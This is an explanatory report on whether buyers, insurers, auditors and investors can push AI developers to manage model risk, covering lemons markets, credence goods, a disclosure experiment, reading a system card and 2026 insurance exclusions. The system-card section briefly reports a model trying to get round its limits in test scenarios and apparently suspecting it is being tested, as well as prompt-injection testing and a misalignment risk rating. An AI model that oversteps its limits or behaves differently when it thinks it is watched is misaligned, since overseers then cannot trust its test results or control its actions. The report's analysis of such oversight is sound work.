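# Can buyers, insurers and boards assess AI model risk, and what can disclosure supply?

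## The argument that markets can make AI developers careful

Market discipline is pressure on a company to be careful that comes from its customers, insurers, investors and lenders rather than from a regulator. The idea is well established in banking. When a bank takes on bad risks, the people who fund it can charge more or lend less, and a bank that nobody will fund fails. In *Market discipline and financial stability* (2001), a speech he gave as general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, a bank that serves central banks), Crockett attributed this power to prices, which combine many lenders' beliefs about a borrower. He wanted bank supervisors to rely on market discipline more, though he did not think it could keep the financial system stable by itself. *Three observations on market discipline* (2003), a later BIS speech, takes the same view that market discipline is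 necessary but not sufficient for financial stability.

Some people now make a similar argument about AI. They say that frontier developers, the small number of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, will keep AI model risk down because carelessness would lose them customers, insurance cover and capital. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among these companies. AI model risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm their models can cause by making errors, helping people who mean harm, or taking actions that nobody intended. (Bankers use "model risk" differently, for errors in their financial models.)

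### Four channels

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that large companies hold back from AI because they cannot measure its risks and do not know how to manage them. To keep sales up, some AI vendors have responded with unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover whatever the customer loses. Tomei and colleagues call this a market failure because companies do not measure the costs that AI could impose on them and nobody puts a price on the harm to outsiders. They argue that if someone did measure and price these costs and harms, money would move towards careful developers. They also think financial incentives have an advantage over regulation, which critics attack as bad for growth, because the incentives are self-enforcing.

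They borrow a formula from finance to show what uncertainty costs a company:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

E(X) is the average return the company expects from an AI investment. The standard deviation, σ(X), measures how widely the actual return could vary, and λ measures how much the company dislikes that variation. The risk-adjusted value, RAV, is the expected return minus a deduction based on σ(X) and λ.

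In an invented example, two AI projects each earn $50,000 unless the model fails. A failure in the chatbot project costs $10,000 and happens one time in ten. A failure in the power-grid project costs $1 billion and happens one time in a million. The average loss is $1,000 either way, so E(X) is $49,000 for both, but σ(X) is $3,000 for the chatbot and about $1 million for the grid. With λ at 0.1, the chatbot project is worth $48,700 and the grid project is worth roughly minus $51,000. A company that knew those odds and would have to pay for a failure would buy the chatbot and turn down the grid software, which would give the grid software's developer a reason to make it safer. Tomei and colleagues add that during a burst of hype companies may underestimate σ or behave as if λ were lower than it is.

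They name four channels through which this pressure could reach developers.

- **Insurance.** An insurer can charge more for riskier AI, refuse customers who fall below a standard, or exclude certain losses. In this it works a little like a private regulator. Tomei and colleagues point to commercial property in the United States, where premiums went up in disaster-prone areas and owners put on new roofs to get better rates.
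- **Auditing.** An outside examiner checks a company and usually makes the result public. A company that expects the examiner has a reason to tighten its controls beforehand, since a bad result can cost it reputation or money.
- **Procurement.** Large buyers write safety requirements into their purchasing terms, and requirements that many buyers share turn into a standard. The case study here is NASA's Apollo programme.
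- **Investor due diligence.** Investors look into a company's risks before they hand over money, so that capital goes to companies that manage them. Here the case study is the BP oil spill.

Others have reached the same conclusion through different arguments. *Operational Agency* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues that big technology companies already advertise their safety measures to stand out from competitors. It also argues that AI liability insurance could develop as cyber insurance did, from broad, expensive policies to specialised ones that reward particular security controls.

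Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, formally models the market-discipline argument. One AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents hurt only the firms, but the provider still gains from safety because a safer model is worth more to each firm and the provider can bargain for part of that value. In Tsoy's results, competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may spend too little because it collects only a share of the benefit.

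Tomei and colleagues want governments to help build the market, for instance with subsidies and common standards, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society. They treat standardised disclosure by AI companies as the foundation for all four channels.

### Four conditions

Each channel relies on someone to react, whether a hospital that buys a chatbot, an insurer that writes a policy, or a fund that buys shares. That reaction makes a developer more careful only under four conditions.

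1. **The information exists.** Somebody has found out how often the model causes harm and how bad the harm is, and the party can get hold of the findings.
2. **The party can interpret it.** It can turn test results and descriptions of safeguards into a judgement about its own risk.
3. **The party bears enough of the loss to care.** If the harm happens, a good part of the bill comes to it.
4. **Its reaction changes what the developer does.** When it walks away or asks for a higher price, the developer notices and spends more on safety.

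These are close to the prerequisites that Crockett listed for banks: sufficient information, the ability to process it, the right incentives, and mechanisms for exercising discipline. He thought all of them shaky, even in banking, with its long history of measuring risk. Information tends to be scarce because whoever produces it pays the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Interpreting it is hard because past experience is a poor guide to future returns and betting against the crowd is risky, even when the crowd is wrong. Investors can also react too late, so that a bank's funding costs rise only after the damage has built up.

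The argument fails if any one of its conditions is missing. A small software company might read and understand every test result and stand to lose everything, yet still have no influence on the developer because its subscription is a tiny share of the developer's revenue.

### Everyday failures and tail risks

AI model risk has two parts, likelihood and severity, and a party can know a lot about one and almost nothing about the other.

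Everyday failures, such as a false answer or a leaked file, are frequent and do fairly little damage. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency loses some goodwill. The agency can find out how often this happens by asking the chatbot a thousand typical questions and counting the bad answers.

A tail risk is a rare event with very large losses, such as the malicious use of a model to develop a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of misuse among the risks that outside auditors should examine. Counting past attacks gives little evidence of how likely one is, because ten years without an attack would be expected whether the true chance were one in a thousand per year or one in a million. For an insurer, that thousandfold difference is the difference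 between a premium it could charge and one that nobody would pay. Evidence about likelihood has to come from other sources, such as tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up.

Tsoy's model deliberately excludes catastrophic risks. It assumes that accidents become less frequent, smoothly and predictably, as developers add safety training data, which is reasonable for bad chatbot answers. Crockett noticed a related divide in finance. He said lenders rank borrowers against one another fairly well but are worse at pricing risks to the whole economy, and that their indicators tend to show the least risk near the peak of a boom.

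### When someone else pays

One way the condition about bearing the loss can fail is through an externality, which is harm that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Suppose a bank subscribes to an AI model that writes software, and a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital. The patients never bought anything from the developer, and the bank has no reason to cancel because its own work went fine. The formula above also leaves out externalities unless someone adds them, because Tomei and colleagues define E(X) as the company's private return.

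Moral hazard means that people have less incentive to take care when someone else pays for the loss. A driver with full insurance, for example, may park less carefully. Crockett warned that badly designed safety nets for banks leave the gains private and spread the costs over the public, which gives everyone less reason to find out what the bank is doing. The unlimited indemnities that AI vendors offer move the loss to the vendor, which ought to make the vendor more careful, but they could give the customer less reason to check the model. An indemnity is also worth no more than the vendor can pay, and a vendor that could not pay the full damages a court might award, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has less to fear from liability.

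### How good sellers leave a market

Even a buyer who bears the whole loss may be unable to tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, examined this problem using second-hand cars. The owner knows whether the car is any good but the buyer does not, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons" in American slang) have to sell at the same price.

Autor's (2004) lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, give an example in which a good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and a lemon is worth $1,000. Owners will accept $1,600 for a good car and $800 for a lemon, so with full information every car would be sold and both sides would gain.

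If buyers cannot tell good cars from lemons and 40% of the cars are lemons, a car picked at random is worth 0.6 × $2,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $1,600 to a buyer. That is just enough for owners of good cars to sell. If half the cars are lemons, the average drops to $1,500, and owners of good cars keep them because they want $1,600. Buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price falls to between $800 and $1,000. Some buyers would still pay $2,000 for a good car, and owners would gladly sell at that price, but the owners cannot prove that their cars are good.

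Akerlof showed that the market can collapse entirely. In his own version, quality varies continuously, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its seller. At any price, the only owners who will sell are those whose cars are worth less than that price to them. The average car on offer is then worth half the price to its seller and three quarters of the price to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price. Economists call the general problem adverse selection. Akerlof also found it in insurance, where raising the premium drives out healthy customers first and leaves those most likely to claim.

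Brundage and colleagues apply this to frontier AI. A responsible developer pays for expensive safety work, while a less cautious competitor can make similar claims for less money. If customers cannot see the difference, they will not pay extra for the safety work.

Akerlof listed ways out of this problem, including brand names, licences and guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller. Autor adds an opposite result, in which sellers reveal quality voluntarily. He imagines paintings worth between nothing and $100,000 to their sellers and 50% more to buyers. If sellers can get a free appraisal that everyone trusts, owners of the best paintings get one straight away to prove their quality. Buyers then treat the lack of an appraisal as a bad sign, so owners of the next-best paintings get one too, and so on until only the owner of a worthless painting has nothing to gain. But the appraisal has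 to be credible and cheap. If it costs $5,000, owners don't appraise paintings worth less than $10,000 to them, and those paintings don't sell.

### Self-reports, outside evaluations and audits

Three kinds of assessment come closest to an appraisal of an AI model, and they differ in who does the checking and how much the checker can see.

The most common source of information about a model's risks is the developer's own report, called a system card. Developers publish it with a new model, and it covers the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they put in place. Nobody knows the model better than the developer, but the developer is also selling it and decides what to test and publish.

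In a third-party evaluation, a body other than the developer tests the model. Government institutes in the UK and the US have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. But independent evaluators often have limited access. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field as of December 2025, found that most outside evaluators could only type questions into the model and read its answers. Most of the tests were also run only once, and developers change their models often.

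An audit is an outside check of whether a developer's practices and statements meet a stated standard. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 95 out of 100 dangerous requests, an auditor would check whether the company's public claims about refusals are true, whether the model on sale is the one that was tested, and whether the company follows its own rules on when to hold back a release. This requires internal records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out serious deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and think the top two cannot yet be achieved. One of the first examples of current practice is a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Several of them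 work for testing organisations, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI, so they have an interest in seeing more audits. They also acknowledge that auditors failed to stop the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and that the public still tends to believe a clean audit means there is no fraud, which is more than auditors promise.

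## Buyers choosing between AI systems whose quality they cannot see

Akerlof's car buyers could not tell a good car from a lemon, and people who choose between AI tools often have the same trouble. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, recreated the problem in an online experiment. They recruited 330 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave each 30 yes-or-no decisions. Participants decided whether a photograph of skin showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine, with ten decisions of each kind.

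For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15% of the time. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence. Participants found out immediately whether the answer was right, but they couldn't keep using a good system because the next decision came with ten new ones.

Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, and Erlei and colleagues did not tell participants how many. The groups also saw different information:

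- **No disclosure.** Participants saw only the systems' names.
- **Partial disclosure.** They also saw an accuracy score of about 65% or 90%. Every good system had the high score, but so did a third of the poor ones, since a system can do well on a standard test and badly on real cases.
- **Full disclosure.** They saw the accuracy score and a rating of the data behind the system, which together identified every good system. Only one group of 30 people got this, with nine poor systems out of ten. The other six groups had 50 people each.

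These settings determine how often an answer from an AI system would be right, depending on how the participant picks one.

| Poor systems out of ten | Picking at random | Picking one with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. With three poor systems, participants should therefore use the AI rather than work alone, whether or not they can see scores. With six, they should use it only if they can see scores, and with nine, only if they have full disclosure.

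### What the labels changed

Participants handed over fewer decisions when more systems were poor, but they adjusted too little. Across the groups with no disclosure or partial disclosure, they handed over 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. When Erlei and colleagues asked them to estimate how many systems were poor, participants guessed too high if the answer was three and too low if it was six or nine. Their guesses did not improve much with practice.

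The accuracy score had no significant effect on how often people used AI, but it helped them pick better systems. With three poor systems, participants who saw scores earned 36 more coins per ten decisions than those who saw only names, or about 1.2 more correct answers. The gain was 24 coins with six poor systems and 8 with nine, and the gain with nine was too small to distinguish from chance. The score also made up for most of the loss when the number of poor systems rose from three to six. Without the score, that increase reduced earnings by about 39 coins per ten decisions. Participants who saw scores and faced six poor systems earned only 14 coins less than those who saw no scores and faced three.

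Full disclosure helped much more, adding 91 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. These participants could identify a system that was right nine times in ten, but they handed over only 58% of their decisions. Delegating too little cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment, the value of about five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI regardless of the label.

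Real purchases are harder. The score in the experiment was free and appeared next to the choice, and participants knew how often it was misleading. A real developer can publish only the tests it does well on. Participants also learned the correct answer every time, whereas a company that screens job applications with AI may never find out which rejected applicants would have been good. On the other hand, a professional buyer knows its own field and can keep a supplier that works. The participants had little experience of the three tasks and stood to lose only ten pence.

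"Quality" in this experiment also meant accuracy, so the results concern everyday failures. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that people might underestimate the risk even with full disclosure if the hidden quality were safety.

Their review of research on other consumer markets suggests that ordinary people use ratings that are simple and easy to notice. Hygiene grades posted in restaurant windows moved customers towards cleaner restaurants and led restaurants to improve. Published ratings of health insurance plans changed which plans people joined. But when food companies could choose whether to print nutrition labels, those with healthy products tended to do so and the others often didn't. Public report cards for hospitals and doctors led some to select their patients, which can improve a score without improving care. Most of this evidence comes from products much simpler than an AI model.

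### When the buyer never finds out

A person who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may act on a wrong answer and never discover it. Economists call a product or service a credence good when buyers cannot verify its quality even after using it. Medical treatment and car repairs are the usual examples. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models how AI companies would compete under these conditions. The paper is theoretical, uses no market data and has not yet been peer reviewed.

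Two companies each choose between a cheap, fast model and a more reliable one. The reliable model saves each user v by making fewer errors, but its slower speed loses them ℓ in convenience. It also costs the company c more per user to run, plus a fixed amount F to build. A company with the reliable model can buy certification, such as an outside audit or a standardised test report. The certificate is always truthful, but only a share s of users understand it. Buying more certification raises s, at a growing cost. The other users choose by price, speed and which product they are used to.

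On average, then, users see the reliable model's advantage as

Δ = s · v − ℓ

If both companies sell the cheap model, each earns t/2, where t measures how reluctant users are to switch provider. A company that moves to the reliable model earns (3t + Δ − c)²/18t, minus F and the cost of certification. Since t/2 equals (3t)²/18t, the move can pay only if Δ is larger than c.

Suppose the reliable model saves each user $10 in errors, costs them $1 in convenience and costs $3 more per user to run. It creates $6 of value per user before fixed costs. If 30% of users understand the certificate, the perceived advantage is 0.3 × $10 − $1 = $2, which is less than the extra $3 running cost, so neither company builds the reliable model. If 60% understand it, the perceived advantage is $5, and the reliable model can make money if fixed costs and the cost of certification are low enough.

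Zhang and colleagues call the first case a quality trap. Both companies sell the unreliable model, although society would be better off if one sold the reliable model. Users who ignored the certificate would also have had fewer errors, but they wouldn't have paid extra for that in advance.

Better certification can end the trap by raising s, for instance if everyone uses the same test and reports the results in the same format. Liability can work even if users don't read the certificate. Suppose the reliable model prevents $4 of harm per user and courts make companies pay for half of the harm they cause. Choosing the reliable model then saves the company $2 per user in damages, which cuts its extra cost from $3 to $1. The perceived advantage of $2 now exceeds that cost, even though 70% of users still ignore the certificate. A third option is to ban the unreliable model, which Zhang and colleagues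 favour for uses such as medicine, where nearly everyone needs reliability. For casual uses, a ban would take away a cheap tool that people are happy with.

The result on certification depends heavily on the assumption that some users ignore the certificate completely. In Autor's example of the paintings, buyers treated a missing appraisal as a bad sign, but Zhang and colleagues leave out that inference. The people in Erlei and colleagues' experiment used a simple score quite well, so s could be high if the certificate were as easy to read. The model also gives every user equal weight, so s could be high in effect if a few expert customers brought in most of a developer's revenue.

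The result on liability also has a weakness, because it holds only if a court can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay. Zhang and colleagues accept that some AI harms are hard to trace. They also warn that too much liability could make developers refuse harmless requests or keep new companies out of the market.

### Reading the Claude Opus 5.5 system card as a customer

Suppose an accountancy firm wants an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to work through its clients' files. The firm already uses Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, and is considering Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, as a replacement.

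The savings are easy to work out. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports a price cut of 20% and Anthropic's estimate that typical work costs about 40% less overall, because the new model also processes less text per task. A firm that spent $100,000 a year on Opus 5 could expect to save about $40,000. To set the risk against that, it would need an estimate of its losses:

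expected yearly loss = tasks per year × chance of failure per task × average cost of a failure

The firm knows how many tasks it has and can guess what a leaked tax return would cost. It needs to get the chance of failure from someone else, and the obvious sources are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 and the company's other publications about the model.

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 through nearly 2,000 simulated scenarios and counted bad behaviour. It found that Opus 5.5 tried to get round its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5, according to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026). The remaining attempts were minor and the model reported them itself, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026).

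That is good news for the firm, but it can't work out its chance of failure from an 85% reduction alone. If Opus 5, the old model, overstepped once in every 1,000 of the firm's tasks, an 85% reduction would cut incidents from 100 to 15 a year over 100,000 tasks. If Opus 5 overstepped once in a million tasks, the firm could expect the same reduction to cut incidents from one every ten years to one every 67 years.

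Even with the raw count from the scenarios, an accountancy firm could not work out how often the model would misbehave on its ordinary files. Anthropic builds the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, basing some on real incidents, so they are a different mix from the firm's work. Exame also reports Anthropic's warning that the model often appears to suspect it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

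The card also compares Opus 5.5 with earlier models. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. In a test of security-related tasks, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. But Anthropic ran that test without the extra safeguards in the product it sells, so the firm cannot treat the result as a failure rate for the product it would buy.

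Anthropic also sorts its models by whether they pass certain thresholds. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with making known chemical or biological weapons (which it calls CB-1) but not new ones (CB-2). It bases this on tests, but the result is a category, and the harm would almost certainly fall on people other than the accountancy firm.

**Ordinal ratings.** An ordinal rating ranks things without showing how far apart they are. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low" for Opus 5.5. Two months earlier, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described the risk from a related model, Claude Fable 5, as very low and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the rating for Opus 5 itself as "very low", though higher than for models released before Mythos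 Preview.

Opus 5.5 had a worse rating than Opus 5, even though it behaved better in the scenario tests. Anthropic had changed the rating three weeks before Opus 5.5 came out. It explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that incidents involving the behaviour of models in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of its own assessment. That is an honest reason to change a rating, but a customer who compared only the two ratings would conclude that Opus 5.5 was more dangerous than Opus 5.

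Anthropic explains the reasoning behind "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its case is a series of claims expressed in words. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment did exist, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Turning those words into a number requires guessing. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean that the safeguards fail 40% of the time, which gives a 2% chance of catastrophe. Another could just as reasonably choose 0.1% and 20%, which gives 0.02%, a hundredth of the first estimate.

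Another problem for the accountancy firm is that the rating mostly concerns somebody else's risk. Anthropic argues in the report that known kinds of misalignment are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of its models than through its internal use. If an agent emailed a client's accounts to the wrong person, that would be a serious loss for the firm but would not count as a catastrophe.

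According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, also tested the model before its release. That gives the firm more reason to trust Anthropic's general picture, but it doesn't supply the missing number.

### How a contract can divide the loss

A customer that cannot estimate the risk can try to get the developer to accept it by contract. The terms that matter most are the liability cap, which limits how much the customer can recover from the developer, and the indemnity, which may cover only certain losses, often claims that third parties bring against the customer.

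Suppose the accountancy firm pays $60,000 a year for the model, and the agent sends confidential files to the wrong people. The firm spends $500,000 repairing the damage and owes its clients $1.5 million. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, and the indemnity covers only copyright claims, the developer pays at most $60,000 of the $2 million loss, or 3%. The firm has a strong reason to check the model beforehand, but the developer has little financial reason to prevent this kind of failure unless it fears losing customers.

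An unlimited indemnity for clients' claims would shift at least $1.5 million of the firm's losses to the developer. Like liability in Zhang and colleagues' model, it would make the unreliable product more expensive to sell even if no customer understands the system card. It would also create moral hazard, because the firm would have less reason to prevent those losses.

In theory, customers could infer something about a model's quality from a generous indemnity. An indemnity costs less to offer if failures are rare, so a developer with a reliable model can afford better terms than a competitor with an unreliable one, just as a seller of good cars can afford a longer guarantee. But a vendor desperate for sales might offer an unlimited indemnity without knowing its own failure rate. A customer would also have to read the exclusions, since an unlimited indemnity for copyright claims would not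 cover losses from a leaked file.

Zhang and colleagues point out that within organisations the buyer, the user and whoever bears the harm are often different people. In the accountancy firm, a manager might choose the model for its price, the staff would use it, and a client would be harmed if it sent their tax return to a stranger.

### What large buyers can test for themselves

Large companies can try a model on their own work instead of relying on its system card. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the consulting company Deloitte did this with Opus 5.5. When reviewing code with known bugs, Opus 5.5 caught 72% of them at its lowest effort setting, while Opus 5 caught 56% at a high setting and raised more false alarms.

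This figure is more useful to Deloitte than "low" because it comes from the company's own code reviews and has a clear denominator, and Deloitte presumably knows what a missed bug tends to cost. Exame and Mynavi News both report that Anthropic itself says small differences on public benchmarks have become a less reliable guide to differences in real use. This makes a private test more valuable.

Customer accounts of Opus 5.5 also give some idea of what companies check, though they come from customers that got the model early and were pleased with it. Clio, a software company, let it work overnight on six codebases and praised its focus and short comments. Another tester found that it checked and fixed 200,000 lines of code in under three hours, compared with more than 20 for Opus 5. Exame lists GitHub, Spotify, Stripe and Deloitte among the companies that reported greater efficiency. These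 results concern speed, cost and the quality of the work, which fits Zhang and colleagues' prediction that customers reward what they can easily see, although companies may also have run safety tests without reporting them.

A buyer's own tests can reveal frequent failures but may miss rare ones. If a company runs 1,000 test tasks and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, because at that rate a clean run of 1,000 would happen one time in 20. At the same rate, a million tasks a year would produce about 3,000 failures. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure. It could afford that many only if the tests were cheap and a computer could mark them.

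The tests also have to cover the product the company will use. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. A bank that tried Opus 5.5 on security work might therefore be evaluating Opus 4.8 without realising it, and would need to test again if Anthropic changed the arrangement.

Buyers have more control over severity. Anthropic has released a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what an agent can reach, and published its code so that a customer's security team can inspect it. The accountancy firm could let the agent read files but not send emails. The firm still wouldn't know how often the agent would try to email the wrong client, but those attempts would fail.

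Tests and sandboxes do little about harm outside the buyer's own use. Deloitte's code reviews provide no evidence about what a criminal could do with the same model, and Deloitte has little reason to pay for a test that would provide it.

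## Insurers: the exclusions of 2026 and the policies sold instead

The accountancy firm could not work out how often its AI agent would fail. An insurer ought to do better, because it sees the claims of many clients and loses money when it misjudges them. It sets its price with a simple sum:

premium = frequency × severity + loading

Frequency is how many claims the insurer expects from a client each year, and severity is what the average claim costs. The loading covers expenses and profit, plus a margin in case the estimates are wrong. If one delivery van in 20 has an accident each year and the average accident costs $8,000, the expected loss is $400 per van. An insurer with decades of accident records might charge $500.

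Suppose the same insurer thinks a client's chatbot could cause a $1 million claim, but can't tell whether to expect one every 20 years or every 1,000. The expected loss could be from $1,000 to $50,000 a year. If the insurer charges $50,000 to be safe, clients with reliable chatbots will go without cover and clients with bad ones will sign up, which is adverse selection again.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) against nine criteria of insurability that the actuary Berliner published in 1982. It rated the most serious problems as the size of the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss, and how much clients know that insurers don't, though it called these ratings subjective. It also warned that the amount insurers add to premiums for uncertainty could make cover too expensive for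 small businesses.

### Few past losses to learn from

Insurers have very little claims history for AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, looked at 14 products that explicitly cover AI losses and found no published claims record for any of them. Two of the best-known sellers had been writing such policies for less than two years.

Publicly known AI losses vary enormously. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed a customer. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used deepfakes of its executives. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. An insurer would price bad customer service, fraud and copyright separately, so the wide range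 is less of a problem than it looks, but each category has few claims to average.

Past claims may also be a poor guide to future ones. According to Testudo, which sells AI insurance and so benefits if companies worry about lawsuits, the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. A cumulative count can only rise, but CSIS also cites Testudo's figure of 137% growth between 2024 and 2025 alone. At that pace, an insurer that based its prices on last year's claims would charge too little.

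Insurers often don't know which clients use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 people in that market in mid-2025. It reported that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, and that insurers collected little information about AI use before selling a policy.

### When a thousand clients share one model

More data would not solve every problem. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance every year of losing $10 million because of AI. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, or $100 million. If one client's failure has nothing to do with another's, the standard deviation is

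$10 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $31 million

so most years will cost between $70 million and $130 million. Now suppose all 1,000 clients use the same model, and the losses come from a fault in that model. Either every client loses $10 million or none does. These are correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once because they share a cause.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
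|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | about $31 million | about $995 million |
| Typical year | about ten claims | no claims |
| Worst year in a hundred | about $180 million | $10 billion |

An insurer has to keep enough money to pay for a bad year. If investors want 5% a year on that money at risk, the insurer with independent losses has to add about $9,000 to each client's premium to survive the worst year in a hundred, while the insurer with the shared model has to add $500,000. Clients of the second insurer would have to pay $600,000 a year for protection against a 1% chance of losing $10 million, and few would accept.

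The insurer with the shared model would also learn very little from experience. After ten years, it would have a 90% chance of having seen no claims, and might conclude that AI insurance was very profitable. An insurer with independent losses would have seen about 100 claims by then, enough to estimate the failure rate well.

The second case is extreme, because real clients use different models for different jobs. A fault that made a model misread tax rules would not affect a hospital. But even a small shared risk can make total losses much more variable. If one tenth of each client's 1% risk came from a shared fault and the rest from the client's own mistakes, the standard deviation would be about $318 million, ten times as high as with independent losses.

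According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could cope with one $400 million loss but not with 1,000 or 10,000 claims from a single AI provider's error.

Insurers already handle some correlated losses, such as hurricane damage. One method is a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Leung and colleagues argue that this is harder for AI because no one has agreed on what event should trigger payment. Wind speed can serve as a trigger for hurricanes, but withdrawals and outages are less reliable triggers for AI, because a developer could withdraw a faulty model without causing any insured losses, or cause large losses without an outage. They expect simpler measures to come first, such as capping how much an insurer will pay for failures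 at one AI provider, or having clients keep a second provider ready.

### Silent cover and the forms that remove it

Silent AI coverage means that an older policy covers AI losses it neither names nor excludes. For example, most large companies have general liability insurance, which pays if they injure outsiders or damage outsiders' property. If a pharmacy's chatbot told a customer to take a dangerous dose, the pharmacy's insurer might have to pay, even though nobody had chatbots in mind when writing the policy.

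Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Insurers never charged for this silent cover, but many clients rely on it. In the Geneva Association's survey of business insurance customers, more than 60% of medium-sized and large companies believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI.

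Exclusions are the quickest way for an insurer to get rid of a risk it hasn't priced. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk, writes standard policy language that insurers across the United States use. In January 2026 it made three optional exclusions available for general liability policies, which the National Law Review describes:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, if the harm arises from generative AI.
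- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and damage from a company's products or finished work, such as a building that a contractor has already handed over.

The words "arising out of" in the broadest form could exclude claims in which AI played only a small part. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does everything else by hand. If that estimate contributes to an accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. The definition of generative AI is also broad. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes it as covering any system trained on data that can create content or responses. Courts have not yet decided how broadly insurers can apply the exclusion.

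The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion. CSIS reports that it applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's lawyer might trigger it just by mentioning AI in the lawsuit. An article in the National Law Review notes that ordinary office software now includes AI, which could let an insurer argue that the exclusion applies in almost any dispute.

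The ISO forms would probably not affect the accountancy firm if its agent leaked tax returns, because the firm would normally claim for that under its cyber or professional liability policy. Berkley's exclusion would matter more, since it applies to professional liability, among other kinds of cover.

These exclusions do little to make AI developers careful. CG 40 47 removes cover however safe the client's model is, so it gives the client no financial reason to prefer a safer one. It could lead some companies to use less AI or check its output more closely, but an insurer that has excluded AI has no further reason to find out which models cause harm.

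### What the count of 2,369 exclusions measures

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The number comes from Trades Coverage, Levin's company, which searched the public databases where insurers file their policy forms with state regulators.

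Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage found 4,078 filing records up to 31 July, 2,369 of them already in force. The records cover the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota, and they include several kinds of insurance besides general liability. Monthly filings rose from none in mid-2025 to a peak of 413 in February.

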